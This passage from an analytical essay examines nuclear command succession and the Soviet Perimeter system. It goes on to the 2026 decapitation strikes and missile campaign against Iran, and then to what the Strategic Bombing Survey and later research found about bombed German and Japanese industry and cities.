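Perimeter protects against the loss of both the leaders and the ordinary communications network. Sources disagree about how much of it is automatic. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical steps and the machinery did the rest. Lewis and Tertrais say that officers give the order and that a fully automatic version was never built, and Edelman agrees that a person makes the decision. Lewis and Tertrais could draw on a later book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), had helped perfect the system. Their version is more likely to be right, but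 Russia has published very little. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another insider said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching at once. A false radar alarm alone could not trigger it, because it also needed actual explosions. But it would not work unless someone had switched it on before the attack, and it could not deter anyone while it was secret.

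### More people who can launch

Lewis and Tertrais use the political scientist Peter Feaver's term "always/never dilemma" for the conflict behind all these choices. Nuclear weapons should always fire when the lawful authority orders it, and never otherwise. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of killing or cutting off each person who can order a launch, and each year each of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly ordering one. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

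| People who can order a launch | Chance that an attack silences them all | Chance of a wrongful launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 7 | 48% | 19% |
| 22 | 10% | 48% |

The odds are invented, but whatever the real odds are, adding people lowers the first risk and raises the second. The protection is useful only if an attack comes, while the danger of a wrongful launch exists every year. Governments can reduce that danger by allowing a launch only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. The remaining risk is greatest in a crisis, when explosions, broken communication lines and frightened officers are most likely to occur together.

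Some safeguards divide the power to launch nuclear weapons among several people or crews but still allow a launch if some of them are killed. Launching American Minuteman missiles normally takes two crews in separate underground capsules. If only one crew seems to have survived, it can still launch its squadron's 50 missiles, but only after a timer has run for at least half an hour, and any other crew that is still alive can veto the launch. In Russia, Ryabikhin writes, permission requires codes from at least two of three briefcases, held by the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, so the death of one of them would not block the order.

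Other safeguards help the attacker. Until about 1997, American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside. Since then they have needed one, which makes a rogue launch harder but gives an enemy more reason to cut their communications. British crews can still physically launch without an outside code.

A country with hidden weapons can also wait longer before retaliating. According to a summary of Blair's 1985 book, one goal it set out was to delay retaliation by at least 24 hours. This would give a successor time to restore communications, and fewer commanders would need advance authority to retaliate.

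An attacker who kills the enemy's leaders may also be left with no one who can order the other side to stop fighting. From the early 1960s, American war plans put the leaders in Moscow and Beijing in a separate target group so that a president could choose to spare them.

### Drills and September 11

No government has had to use these plans after a nuclear attack, and for years U.S. presidents did not rehearse them. On October 6, 1977, Jimmy Carter joined a conference call about an imaginary surprise attack. According to the National Security Archive (2024), this was the first such exercise to involve a president. During the false alarm of November 1979, the president's command plane reportedly taxied without him.

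These plans came closest to a real test on September 11, 2001, when the government activated its plans for continuity and for evacuating leaders, according to the 9/11 Commission's *911 Report*. President Bush was in Florida, and Vice President Cheney was in the bunker under the White House. At one point Bush had to use a cell phone to talk to Cheney, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2004). Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the commission found that officers did not pass the order to the pilots circling Washington and New York because the officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it.

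The hijackers had not attacked the government's communications, and the president was alive throughout. A nuclear attack would have strained those communications far more. But missile crews train constantly to carry out a standard launch order, while the fighter pilots faced a situation nobody had prepared them for.

### Courts, money and food

Nuclear command can work with a few hundred people and a short message, and the American launch order is reportedly about 150 characters long. But ordinary government needs courts that can settle who owns a warehouse, money that a truck driver will accept, and officials who can decide which town gets the grain.

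The United States prepared for some of this. In a 1955 exercise called Operation Alert, thousands of federal employees moved to sites outside Washington, and Eisenhower surprised them by declaring martial law as part of the exercise. He evidently doubted that civilian agencies could cope. From 1969 the Federal Reserve stored several billion dollars in cash in a bunker at Culpeper, Virginia, to resupply banks in the eastern half of the country. The government also stocked public fallout shelters with about 10,000 calories of food per person, roughly five days' normal intake, to last two weeks. By the late 1970s much of the food had spoiled.

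These measures might have helped after a few explosions, but they were tiny compared with the war that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee imagined in 1963, in which up to 93 million Americans died. The Midwest had large stores of grain, but getting it to survivors would have required trains, fuel and someone with the authority to direct both. Switzerland did much more for its people by building shelter places for nearly all of them, but shelters alone could not have restarted the economy after an attack.

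The best protection for ordinary government in the United States was its division among fifty states and about 3,000 counties, which was not planned as a defense. These states and counties have their own officials, police and records, and many would have survived an attack that destroyed Washington. They could have kept order and rationed local supplies, but not replaced a national currency or a fuel network. Governments in exile, such as those of the Second World War, can preserve a legal claim to rule but can't run the courts at home.

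Later federal plans gave priority to nuclear command. Carter's directive on continuity of government, signed in June 1980, was still classified when Burr wrote in 2012. The known parts concern the survival of the presidency and its links to the nuclear forces.

### Arrangements in 2026

Edelman thinks American continuity plans need a thorough overhaul because the attention they received after September 11 has faded. Much of the command network is past its intended service life. The Air Force is replacing the E-4B, the large jet that serves as a flying command post, and the Navy is modernizing its TACAMO aircraft. Both programs rely more on mobility than on hardened structures.

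Russia and China have tested weapons that can destroy satellites, and Russia appears to be developing one that would set off a nuclear explosion in space. Edelman thinks decapitation, however unlikely, is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. He argues in his study for more spending on command systems, but grants that the new weapons don't prove an intention to attack.

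Other countries have kept their Cold War arrangements. Britain changed prime ministers in July 2026, and Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) lists writing four letters on what to do in a nuclear attack among the least-known duties of the office. Edelman reports that Russian military writers still generally want people to make launch decisions, but giving machines that authority may return to the agenda if relations worsen quickly.

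Edelman wants senior American officials to rehearse their continuity plans regularly and the government to publicize the rehearsals. Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter were secret for years, and an enemy that doesn't know about such arrangements may attack because it believes the government couldn't give orders afterward.

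## The 2026 strikes on Iran's leaders and missiles

On February 28, 2026, Israeli aircraft killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a war that Israel and the United States had planned together. The two countries then bombed Iran for nearly 40 days, attacking commanders, mobile launchers and underground missile stores while the government had to replace its leaders. The war therefore tested succession, dispersal and hardening together, though only against conventional weapons and without an invasion.

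### A meeting moved to the morning

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* bases its account of the attack on interviews with unnamed security officials. For much of the previous year, Israeli intelligence had watched the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers. The allies planned to hit them in the opening barrage, and changed the timing at the last minute when Israel learned that a meeting set for the evening of February 28 had moved to the morning. The missiles also killed the head of the defense council, the chief of the armed forces, the defense minister and at least a dozen other senior figures. The dead included the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army and runs Iran's missile program.

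Iran had routed its internet traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut off its citizens' access. This made its leaders easier to find, because an intruder in those hubs could read the messages of the leaders' guards, advisers and relatives. Israel had broken into street cameras, payment systems and the databases where Iran's security forces listed their emergency headquarters. A classified AI system searched all this material for clues to where the leaders were. Iran had restricted the guards' use of mobile phones, but the guards checked their phones when their shifts ended.

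The leaders also had bunkers and tunnels beneath the compound that they didn't use. Khamenei was above ground in his residence, although talks had broken down and the United States had just completed its largest military buildup in the region in two decades. "Nobody can explain it," an Israeli official told the newspaper. The attack therefore gives little evidence about whether the bunkers would have held.

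The attackers' stated aims went beyond killing leaders. According to The Jerusalem Post, the United States wanted to sink Iran's navy, destroy its missiles and drones, and prevent Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. Israel also wanted to weaken the regime enough that it could fall.

Iran had already lost many commanders and launchers in a 12-day war in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Israel's opening strikes in that war killed much of the military leadership, including Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' missile force. Iran also used up much of its missile stock. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington institute that sees a strong case for renewed strikes, estimates that Iran fired 2,200 to 2,400 missiles in four rounds of fighting between 2024 and 2026. Even so, the Israeli military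 believed that Iran began the 2026 war with about 2,500 missiles able to reach Israel.

### A successor who cannot appear

Khamenei had no official successor, because Iran had abolished the post of deputy leader in 1989. But under the constitution, an interim council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric took over the next day. On March 8 the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Israel had bombed the assembly's headquarters in Qom when it expected dozens of members to be there, but they had met online.

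Iran had prepared more thoroughly at lower levels. An Iranian defense official said that each commander had named successors three ranks down. If an attacker has a 70% chance of killing each of four people, and these chances are independent, the chance of killing all four is 24%. If all four attend the same meeting, the chance is close to 70%. By about the end of March, Israel counted more than 250 senior officials killed, including Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. But Iran kept filling the posts, often with more militant people.

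Mojtaba Khamenei was at the compound on February 28 and survived, badly injured, partly because he had gone into the garden. He has not appeared in public since. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages, according to an AFP report in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July and sent no message. A succession plan can fill an office within days, but a leader who has to hide to stay alive can do only part of the job.

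Other people have gained power as a result. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, Vatanka (2026) argued in March that the Guards' tightening grip mattered more than the succession, and reported that American intelligence expected the regime to survive, weaker but more hardline. *Who is in charge of Iran?* (Goat, 2026) described factions trying to exploit the power vacuum. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures told Perry (2026) in August that the Guards might now dominate the main decisions.

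A more recent account gives the new leader a larger role. Azizi (2026) writes in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power and that in August he chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council. The appointment is firmer evidence than rumors about Khamenei's health, but it doesn't settle whether he is directing the Guards or approving what they have decided. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they see only written orders and deputies.

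### Orders given in advance

The Guards had been preparing to fight without central direction since 2005. During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, they had seen Iraqi units that needed permission for even basic maneuvers lose contact with their leaders. Their strategy, mosaic defense, gives each of Iran's 31 provinces its own command and resources, and lets local commanders act on goals set beforehand. Soon after the war began, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said units were acting in an "independent and somewhat isolated" way on general instructions, according to an article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Iran's Decentralized Mosaic Defense Strategy*.

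The speed of Iran's reply suggests that the command arrangement helped. In June 2025, Iran took 18 hours to fire its first missiles. JINSA, a Washington security institute, reports in *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* that in 2026 Iran fired barrages at Israel and several Gulf states on the first day, even though its supreme leader and top commanders were dead. But Iran had had weeks to watch American forces gather, and could have prepared those first barrages under any system of command.

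Local commanders also made mistakes. Early in the war, Iranian weapons struck neighboring Oman, and Araghchi blamed units that the government could not contact. Michael Connell, who studies Iran's forces at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, thought the local units' fighting was disjointed. Eisenhower feared the same danger from commanders with advance authority to use nuclear weapons, though a stray nuclear missile could start a nuclear war rather than cause a diplomatic problem.

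### Why the government did not fall

The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026) attributes Iran's resilience to decentralized command, while Small Wars Journal attributes it to dispersed tactics and fire coordinated across several fronts. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Pape, Yeganeh (2026) argues more broadly in *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* that modern armies are too complicated for anyone to run in detail from the top, so even highly centralized states spread decisions among many commanders. In Iran, power was also divided among the Guards, the army, the security agencies and the civil administration.

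Yeganeh adds that killing a leader does not create a force ready to replace the government. A coup needs officers and politicians willing to take part, and an uprising needs an organized network that can take power. Iranians had reason to be afraid to try, because the authorities had killed protesters and cut off the internet in January. When some people celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets, security forces fired on them. Israeli officials had hoped the war would weaken the regime enough to bring it down, but a month into the bombing no large protests had begun.

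Mosaic defense explains the continued missile fire better than it explains the government's survival. A provincial commander with his own launchers can keep fighting after losing contact with Tehran, but his launchers don't stop a crowd from storming a ministry. Repression and the lack of an organized opposition better explain why the streets stayed quiet, though nobody can measure how much each contributed. The war also didn't test mosaic defense against an invasion, which it was partly designed for. An invading army might have supplied the force that was lacking to take over the government, or it might have spent years fighting the provincial commands one by one.

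Removing a leader can produce a more compliant government. Yeganeh's example is Venezuela, where Delcy Rodríguez replaced Nicolás Maduro after his removal and has put up only token resistance to American demands. In Iran, the attackers killed the leader, but his son succeeded him and expressed the same hostility toward them in his messages.

### Launches fell by 90%

According to JINSA, Iran's missile launches fell by 90% in the first days of the war, a faster drop than in June 2025, when they fell by 82% over the first five days. The institute estimated that Iran had lost about 75% of its launchers and argued that every launch helped the attackers find another launcher. It expected Iran to lose the ability to hit Israel within days, or a week at most.

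Iran was still firing a month later. In early April a Western official estimated that it could launch 15 to 30 ballistic missiles and 50 to 100 attack drones a day, as The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) reported. On April 3 the United Arab Emirates counted 18 ballistic and four cruise missiles, its highest total in nearly four weeks. An Israeli Air Force official estimated that Iran had just over 1,000 missiles left that could reach Israel. At the rate Iran was then firing at Israel, about 20 a day, they would have lasted about 50 days.

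As in Iraq in 1991, launches fell partly because the attacks suppressed launchers, not only because they destroyed them. American officials thought Iran was deliberately firing slowly to save its missiles. Crews moved their launchers after firing or kept them in bunkers and caves, and some of the launchers the attackers destroyed were probably decoys. JINSA was right that Iran had to choose between firing more and keeping its launchers, but it underestimated how long Iran could fight by firing a few missiles at a time.

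The remaining missiles still did serious damage. One attack cut output at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plants by 17%, and another destroyed an American radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia. In late March, President Trump explained why even a 99% success rate would not protect ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. He called the last 1% "unacceptable" because a single missile could hit a ship worth a billion dollars.

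### Seventy percent left, or a quarter

Published estimates of what survived differ widely. Two of the most favorable to Iran come from American intelligence assessments that The New York Times described in May, as summarized in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026).

| When | Who made the estimate | What they counted | Share left | Reported by |
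|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | JINSA | launchers | about 25% | JINSA |
| Late March | American intelligence | missiles | at least a third, at most two thirds | The Jerusalem Post |
| Early April | American intelligence | launchers | about half | The Soufan Center |
| Early April | Israeli military | launchers | 20 to 25% | The Soufan Center |
| April 5 | Israeli Air Force official | missiles able to reach Israel | about 40% | FDD |
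| May | American intelligence | mobile launchers | about 70% | The New Arab |
| May | American intelligence | ballistic and cruise missiles | about 70% | The New Arab |

Nobody outside Iran knew how many missiles it had before the war. Estimates ran from 2,500 to about 6,000, and JINSA's was higher. Israel tends to count only missiles that can reach its territory, while American estimates also include shorter-range ones aimed at the Gulf. The May missile figure combines ballistic and cruise missiles, which FDD considers misleading. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, called the reports of 70% "not accurate" but gave no other number.

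Another difference is how analysts count undamaged launchers stuck behind collapsed tunnel entrances. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran had 100 launchers, and the bombing wrecked 30, trapped 45 underground and left 25 able to fire. Counting only the launchers Iran could use that night gives 25%, while counting all those that still exist gives 70%. The Israeli figure for April and the American one for May could therefore both be right. The Soufan Center reports that the two countries apparently used different criteria, and FDD notes that the public doesn't know how many launchers were destroyed and how many were only out of reach. The higher number matters more to an attacker who wants to disarm an enemy permanently, because it includes the launchers the enemy can dig out.

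### Digging out the missiles

Iran keeps many of its missiles in tunnel complexes that it calls missile cities. One near Yazd, in central Iran, runs more than 1,500 feet into a granite mountain. Attackers who can't reach the missiles can bomb the entrances and ventilation shafts. The 2026 strikes hit 77% of the visible entrances, according to a CNN investigation cited by the Soufan Center, but Iranian crews sometimes reopened a site within hours. By May, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites, and to 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz.

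American planners had often chosen to seal the tunnels because they were short of bombs that could penetrate deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China. The United States had also used more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 stealthy long-range cruise missiles, and it had only slightly more of the stealthy missiles left than it had used. Analysts at RUSI estimated that breaking into a hardened site might take several hits on the same point, detailed knowledge of its layout, and further attacks to stop repairs. An attacker planning a single blow could not rely on those further attacks.

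Nuclear weapons would have changed this part of the war most. An attacker using them would not have had to ration bunker-busting bombs, and a large explosion at the surface could have buried the entrances under far more rock and crushed shallow tunnels. Fallout could also have kept repair crews away. Iran reopened its tunnels quickly, which is good evidence that sealing entrances with conventional bombs causes only a short delay, but weak evidence that the tunnels would survive a nuclear first strike.

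Repairs continued after the ceasefire of April 8. The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) describes satellite images of excavation at the Dezful missile base and of crews reopening tunnels near Kermanshah. An Israeli military official said Iran had repaired one bombed bridge within days. In October, *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported new construction at an underground airbase that the attackers had struck.

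### Missiles from stored parts

Replacing a factory that makes guidance systems takes more than the bulldozer crew that can reopen a tunnel. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, found that attacks between 2024 and 2026 had targeted more than 40 sites in Iran's ballistic missile industry, almost 20 in its cruise missile industry and more than 20 in its drone industry. The attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion, guidance and final assembly, and also hit universities and carbon fiber, steel and aluminum plants. Cooper told lawmakers that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85% of the industry that supplies Iran's ballistic missiles, drones and navy. That figure combines damaged and destroyed plants, so it doesn't show how long repairs will take.

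Iran was nevertheless building up to 50 ballistic missiles a month by November, about half its prewar rate, according to a Western official cited in *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). At that rate, replacing 1,000 missiles would take at least 20 months. Iran's biggest missile plants were still out of action, and Croucher attributes the output to parts that Iran stockpiled before the war and parts it can still buy abroad. Lamson had written in October that Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from finished components without rebuilding the factories that made them. If Iran is relying on stored parts, production could fall when they run out, unless it has repaired enough plants or found enough suppliers by then.

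Iran's suppliers gave it a reserve outside the area under attack. Its buyers get chemicals, sensors and machine tools through chains of front companies in Hong Kong, Turkey, the Gulf and elsewhere. South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) reported intelligence assessments that Iran had probably added Russian-made weapons to its arsenal during the truce. To cut off this help, the attackers would have had to stop the trade or attack other countries, including Russia and China, which have nuclear weapons. Drones are easier to replace than missiles because civilian workshops can make many of them.

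Officials disagree about how far the rebuilding has gone. In October, Western officials described Iran as well stocked with missiles, but the White House disputed their findings (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). In November, American officials estimated the stock at 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, with low confidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cites a Western official who put it at 1,700 or more. Either estimate would leave Iran enough missiles to fight another war, though fewer than most estimates of its stock in February.

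### The conflict in December 2026

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June that aimed to end the war, but talks have stalled and the two sides still exchange strikes, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in late November. The fighting is less intense than in the spring. An American blockade of Iranian ports had turned back 163 vessels by early December.

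Iran's strongest means of pressure has turned out to be the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's daily oil consumption passed before the war. The United States said in March that it had sunk 92% of the Iranian navy's large vessels, but the Guards had closed the strait mainly with small, fast boats that fired on tankers. Those boats would have remained a threat even if an attacker had destroyed every ballistic missile in Iran. By April oil prices had nearly doubled, and the Soufan Center judged that closing the strait gave Iran more leverage than its missiles and drones did.

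In late November, Iran ordered the Strait of Hormuz closed further while Qatar tried to revive the talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). The closure is incomplete. The American military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months, though tankers still come under attack. American forces destroyed mine-laying sea drones in the strait on November 29 and December 3.

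Rezaei says the strait will stay closed until the United States accepts seven conditions, including lifting the blockade and releasing Iranian money frozen abroad. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that he called them non-negotiable on December 4. Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it has a new government. Rezaei has threatened to answer a new attack with strikes on American bases in Europe and data centers in the Gulf.

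## Bombed industry and cities in the Second World War

It is too early to know how much of Iran's industry will recover from the 2026 bombing, because engineers have had less than a year to repair the factories. The record for Germany in the Second World War is complete. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which had a planned staff of more than 1,000, followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

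### A part that everything needs

American planners hoped to stop the German war economy by destroying a few well-chosen factories. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, trace this idea to the economist Wassily Leontief, who worked for American intelligence during the war. Leontief described an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. In the simplest version of his model, every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits output. A country with enough steel, engines and tires for 1,000 trucks a month, but enough bearings for only 600, can finish only 600.

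Tanks, aircraft and machine tools need ball bearings, which let shafts and wheels turn with little friction. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On August 17, 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants, and their output in September was 35% of its earlier level, which cut Germany's total supply by about a third. A second raid on October 14 badly damaged the plants again.

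The Americans lost 36 bombers in the first raid on Schweinfurt and 62 of 228 in the second. A force that loses 27% of its aircraft in each raid has less than two fifths of them left after three. The bombers had flown beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and they did not return for four months.

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. The bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machines inside. German engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and Germany bought some bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. It also had substantial stocks. If a country loses a third of its supply, a stock equal to three months' normal use covers the gap for nine months. Meanwhile, an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials had the plants repaired and the industry spread over more sites.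 Despite further attacks, output was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944.

Germany could adapt partly because it had been slow to mobilize. Many factories still ran a single shift, and spare machines were plentiful. Even so, some firms ran so short of bearings that they sent motorcycle couriers to Schweinfurt to collect cases of them. The Allies used only about 12,000 tons of bombs against the bearing industry, less than half a percent of their European total. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had been able to repeat the raids every two weeks.

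Aircraft makers recovered even faster. In late February and March 1944, the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. According to its records, it accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. But the air force was losing the ability to use them, because American escort fighters, which could by then fly deep into Germany, were killing its experienced pilots, and it soon lacked the fuel to train enough new ones. German generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational planes to oppose the Allied landings in Normandy in June.

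### Fuel and railways

The attacks on fuel came much closer to the results expected from the bottleneck theory. Germany made nearly all its aviation gasoline in 13 synthetic fuel plants and a little more in three new ones. The plants were too large and complex to break up quickly into small workshops, and aircraft had no other fuel. The Allies began attacking the plants in May 1944 and had hit every major one by July.

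| What Germany produced or moved | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings at Schweinfurt | full output before the August 1943 raid | 35% in September 1943, fully recovered by autumn 1944 |
| Synthetic fuel, tons a month | 316,000 when the attacks began | 107,000 in June 1944, 17,000 in September |
| Synthetic aviation gasoline, tons a month | 175,000 in April 1944 | 30,000 in July, 5,000 in September |
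| Steel, tons a month | 2,570,000 in July 1944 | 1,000,000 in December |
| Tanks and other armored vehicles a month | 1,616 in August 1944 | 1,854 in December |
| Freight cars loaded a week | 900,000 in mid-August 1944 | 700,000 in late October, 550,000 in late December, 214,000 in early March 1945 |

No single raid could have done this. After the attack of May 28, Leuna, the largest of the plants, was partly running again within six days and reached 75% of capacity in early July. If it had kept recovering at that pace, the plant would have lost about 26 days' output, or 7% of a year's. But the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times within a year and kept its average output at 9% of capacity. Up to 350,000 men worked to repair, rebuild and disperse the fuel plants, and they had a saying that the bombers would return the day after they finished rebuilding.

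The fuel plants also supplied other industries. Two of them made 60% of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which was needed for fertilizer and explosives. As nitrogen ran short, munitions workers filled shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it lost its hydrogen supply from the fuel plant at Leuna. After six months, Germany had used up most of its fuel stocks. In early 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no gasoline, so the Soviets overran them.

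The Allies attacked fuel much harder than bearings, so the different results don't by themselves show that fuel was the right target and bearings the wrong one. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* counts 651 attacks and 208,566 tons of bombs, about 17 times the tonnage used against bearings. Only about 15% of the bombs struck their specific targets. By then the Allies also controlled the air, so they could return before repairs were complete. In August 1944 the Soviet army captured the Romanian oil fields, and Germany could not make up that loss through repairs.

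Another group of planners, including the British air marshal Arthur Tedder, wanted to attack the railways and canals that linked the industries. Coal made up about 40% of German rail traffic, and steelworks, power stations and locomotives all burned it. From September 1944, heavy attacks on rail yards, bridges and canals stopped much of the coal from leaving the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The railways' coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half the following February.

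Total output held up fairly well through November, then production fell in nearly every industry. The Survey called the attack on transportation "the decisive blow." That judgment fits the timing, but the advancing armies also contributed to the decline. Nearly a third of the fall in steel production between July and December came from lost territory.

The Allies never made electricity a main target, partly because they believed Germany could switch power from one region to another. The Survey found that this belief was wrong, and that German officials had worried the Allies would notice. More than half the country's generating capacity was in 95 power stations.

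### Many small factories, many deliveries

If a firm splits its factory into ten small plants that each make the complete product, destroying one cuts output by a tenth. If each plant instead makes a different component, the firm has dispersal without redundancy, and it needs reliable transport even if no bomb hits a plant.

Suppose an assembly plant needs ten deliveries, and each independently has a 99% chance of arriving on time. The chance that all ten arrive on time is 90% (0.99^10). If attacks on the railways lower each delivery's chance to 90%, the chance for all ten falls to 35%. A factory that makes most of its own parts and needs only two outside deliveries would still have an 81% chance of receiving both on time.

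In the last winter of the war, the Allies were bombing the yards where German railway workers sorted cars into trains. A full coal train could travel straight to its destination, but smaller shipments had to pass through these yards, so components and half-finished goods were among the first to be held up. The Survey concluded that dispersal had given German industry some immediate relief but in the end added to the problems caused by the attacks on transportation.

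Dispersal still gave valuable relief. German tank makers had dispersed much of their engine and component production, and tank output peaked in December 1944, after months of bombing. An attacker with only one blow could not have waited for the railways to fail. Underground factories avoided direct damage but needed the same deliveries as dispersed ones, and Germany moved only a small part of its war production below ground, mainly certain aircraft and missiles.

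### Cities that grew back

British bombers had meanwhile been attacking whole cities. The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 destroyed about a third of its houses and killed tens of thousands of people. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. But according to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in an encyclopedia article quoted by Econlib (2011), Hamburg had adequate electricity and gas again within a few days. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had recovered 80% of its former productivity.

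The Survey found the same pattern in ten bombed German cities it studied in detail. Until the autumn of 1944, production usually recovered substantially within a few weeks. Most large plants stood at the edges of cities, where they escaped the worst damage. The raids lowered morale, and people would have voted to end the war if they could have, but under a police state most kept working.

The longer recovery is easier to measure in Japan, where American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities. The economists Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed 303 Japanese cities, most of them hardly touched by bombs. They measured damage by the number of deaths and of destroyed buildings per resident, and used these figures to isolate the part of each city's wartime change in population that was due to bombing. They then estimated how far later growth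 reversed it:

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × change during the war + other influences

Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of a city's wartime loss in population share remained after the war. In the simplest estimate, the remaining loss was about zero by 1960. After they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960 and none in 1965. Recovery therefore took 15 to 20 years.

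Many of the people who came back were refugees, since bombing had killed only about 1% of residents in the average city with casualties. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test of recovery because the atomic bombs killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, by the study's count, which Davis and Weinstein consider too low. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most.

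Bombed cities often recovered their old economies as well as their old populations. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, found that a city typically regained its share of manufacturing and even its former industries.

The evidence from Germany is more mixed. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found in 2004 that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities, which had been bombed similarly, did not. East Germany had central planning instead of a market economy, which is a plausible reason for the difference, but it also lost factories that the Soviet Union dismantled and millions of people who left for the West.

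In a 2011 study of Vietnam, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared 584 districts and found that heavier American bombing had not left them poorer, less literate or less densely populated by 2002. The finding extends the Japanese result to a poor, mostly rural country, and to living standards as well as population.

All these studies compare places within one country, which limits what they can show about a blow to a whole society. If bombing had made every Japanese city equally poor, each could have kept its old share of the population. A bombed city could also draw on people, materials and customers from cities that had not been bombed.

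### What the bombs left behind

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill had already tried to explain why countries recover so quickly from war. In a passage that Hirshleifer quotes in Econlib's encyclopedia, Mill argued that people constantly use up and replace most of their goods, so an enemy who destroys those goods forces the survivors to replace them sooner. If most of the people survive and keep their land and skills, they have nearly everything they need to produce as much as before.

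The bombing of Germany fits this explanation well. It destroyed or badly damaged about 20% of homes but killed some 305,000 people, well under 1% of the population. Machinists whose workshops had burned down still had their skills, and their lathes often still worked.

A city's location also outlasts its buildings. A harbor is still useful after its warehouses burn, and roads and railways still meet at the same place. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed center was the main hub of business again within five years, but that the physical advantages the researchers could measure did not explain this. Shopkeepers may have returned because they expected customers and other shopkeepers to do the same.

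Property claims help in a similar way. The owner of a ruined shop will clear the rubble if she expects to keep what she builds there. To rent it out or borrow against it, she also needs courts and money that others accept. West Germany's money had become nearly useless after the war, and many people traded in cigarettes or hid their goods. In June 1948 the occupying powers introduced a new currency, and the authorities lifted many price controls. Goods that people had hidden reappeared in the shops almost overnight, although the factories had not changed. Economists still argue about how much of the later growth came from the reform.

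### Could a country recover from nuclear war?

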